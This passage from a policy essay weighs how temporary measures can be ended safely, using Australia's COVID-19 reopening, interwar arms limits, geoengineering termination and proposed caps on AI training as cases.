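The main drawback of restricting inputs is that it can harm other users. Hospitals and scientists use the same chips as AI developers, so a quota would either restrict them too or need exemptions that companies could exploit. Restricting inputs can also weaken a country's ability to respond if a rival ignores the agreement, as Britain found when it ran short of armour plate. Governments also can't reasonably control some inputs, such as the births that add susceptible people during an epidemic.

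### Keep the means to reimpose the measure

A rebound is easiest to stop while it is small. If infections double every three days, a government that takes two weeks to act will face about 25 times as many cases as when it first noticed the problem.

Some of the tools become less effective during that delay. Conway and colleagues estimate that contact tracing cut transmission by 54% when Australia had few cases, but by only 43% at the peak of Victoria's outbreak in 2020. In the Doherty model with 70% coverage, the country would need strict measures 22% of the time if tracing worked at the lower level, and not at all if it worked at the higher one.

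Australian governments reimposed restrictions against Delta and kept them long enough to vaccinate most adults. They responded much more slowly to Omicron. New South Wales dropped most of its mask rules on 15 December 2021 and restored them nine days later, after daily cases had roughly quadrupled, but it did not return to lockdown. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *COVID-19 Mortality by wave* counts 754 deaths in the state in January 2022, more than in the whole Delta wave.

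Earlier mask rules probably wouldn't have stopped such a contagious variant, and the inquiry concluded that containment could no longer work as it had. Politics also made it harder to act. The inquiry reports that trust between leaders eroded during the pandemic and that attempts to agree on a joint reopening plan failed. According to Open Forum's *Won't be fooled again*, the inquiry also warned that the public would be unlikely to accept many of the same measures in a future pandemic. A government may therefore have the legal power to reimpose a measure without the cooperation that made it work.

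Extending a measure may be easier than bringing it back. Western Australia had planned to open its border on 5 February 2022. InDaily's *Why a Royal Commission into Australia’s pandemic response is a good idea* (2022) reports that the state's premier postponed the opening, citing deaths in the eastern states. The border opened in March, after many more people had received a third dose.

The age-adjusted COVID-19 death rate in New South Wales and Victoria was more than twice Western Australia's in the first nine months of 2022. Western Australia showed no sign of catching up in 2023, when it had 11.7 deaths per 100,000 people, slightly below the 12.6 in New South Wales and 12.4 in Victoria. The state's unusual isolation makes its borders easier to close, but this is good evidence that postponing an exit, as Western Australia did, can prevent deaths and not only delay them.

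Geoengineering operators would have months to react to an interruption, which is why Parker and Irvine recommend keeping backup equipment. Operators would have only weeks if the programme brightened low clouds over the sea, because the particles used for that last only days.

Reimposing a measure is least useful when the hazard can't be reversed. A government could restore a limit on AI training after a dangerous model appeared, but that would not recall copies already stolen or released.

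### Plan for people who act before the end

People who know that a measure is about to end can start behaving as if it already has. Suppose restrictions keep the number of people each case infects at 0.9. Six weeks before reopening, people start seeing each other 20% more often, which raises the number to 1.08. If each round of infection takes five days, there will be nearly five times as many infections on reopening day as there would have been without the extra contact. A country that planned to reopen with hundreds of cases might then have thousands, and Conway and colleagues found that reopening at 70% with thousands of cases led to a larger epidemic.

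Expecting a measure to end soon can also make people more careful. Someone who will be vaccinated in three weeks has a good reason to avoid catching the disease now. The public's response is therefore hard to predict, and a government should watch infections and travel closely in the final weeks.

Governments' preparations are easier to document. The Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests, and Japan designed the *Yamato*, while the limits on them were still in force. Companies could similarly order chips or collect training data during a pause, ready for the first day after it. To limit this, the rules could cover preparation as well as use. They could also be lifted gradually, which gives less of an advantage to whoever is ready first.

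Keeping the exit secret also has drawbacks. The inquiry recommends agreed trigger points for de-escalation because clear ones help people cope and stay engaged. Businesses and hospitals also need time to prepare.

It is better to choose a condition that people can meet only by reducing the hazard. Australia tied reopening to a vaccination target, so people who wanted to reopen sooner had a reason to get vaccinated, and their impatience made reopening safer. With a fixed date, impatient people can only wait or prepare. A safety standard for AI could work like the vaccination target if companies had to make their models safer to pass it. If they could pass by training models to do well on the test, their anticipation would make the condition less reliable.

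### When there is no safe exit

Some hazards will return in full whenever the measures suppressing them end. In the SIR model, temporary restrictions can at best hold total infections to the herd immunity threshold, but Evain and Loeb show that permanent ones can make the total as small as a government likes. For a disease with an R0 of 3 and no prospect of a vaccine, a government that wants fewer than 67% of people to catch it therefore has to keep some measures permanently.

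Permanent measures are realistic when they are cheap and people barely notice them. Cities, for example, permanently treat their drinking water to prevent cholera. Permanent lockdowns would not meet these conditions. In Sri Lanka, malaria surged after spraying stopped in the 1960s. The country eventually eliminated the disease, and it still screens travellers and investigates imported cases.

A large geoengineering programme is harder to justify on these terms, because it must last until someone removes the carbon dioxide or completes a very slow phase-out. With even a 0.5% chance of permanent breakdown each year, a 60-year phase-out would have about a one in four chance of being cut short. Parker and Irvine cite a proposal to forbid deployment without an exit plan based on large-scale carbon removal, and to count the cost of removal as part of the cost of geoengineering. They also calculate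 that if a programme provided no more than 0.4°C of cooling, stopping it suddenly would keep the extra warming within their limit of 0.2°C per decade. A small programme could therefore be acceptable even if a large one were not.

A measure without a safe exit may still be worth adopting for the years of protection it gives, if the hazard would only return to its baseline afterward. But if the return itself would do more harm than the measure had prevented, the only options are to keep the measure permanently or never adopt it. This could be true of rapid warming, or of a long training cap that left companies with a huge overhang and no better way to make AI safe.

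Supporters of a temporary cap on AI should therefore say what evidence would let them lift it. If they can't describe any test that a far more capable system could pass, they are in effect asking for a permanent cap, and they need a plan to enforce it for as long as people can build such systems.
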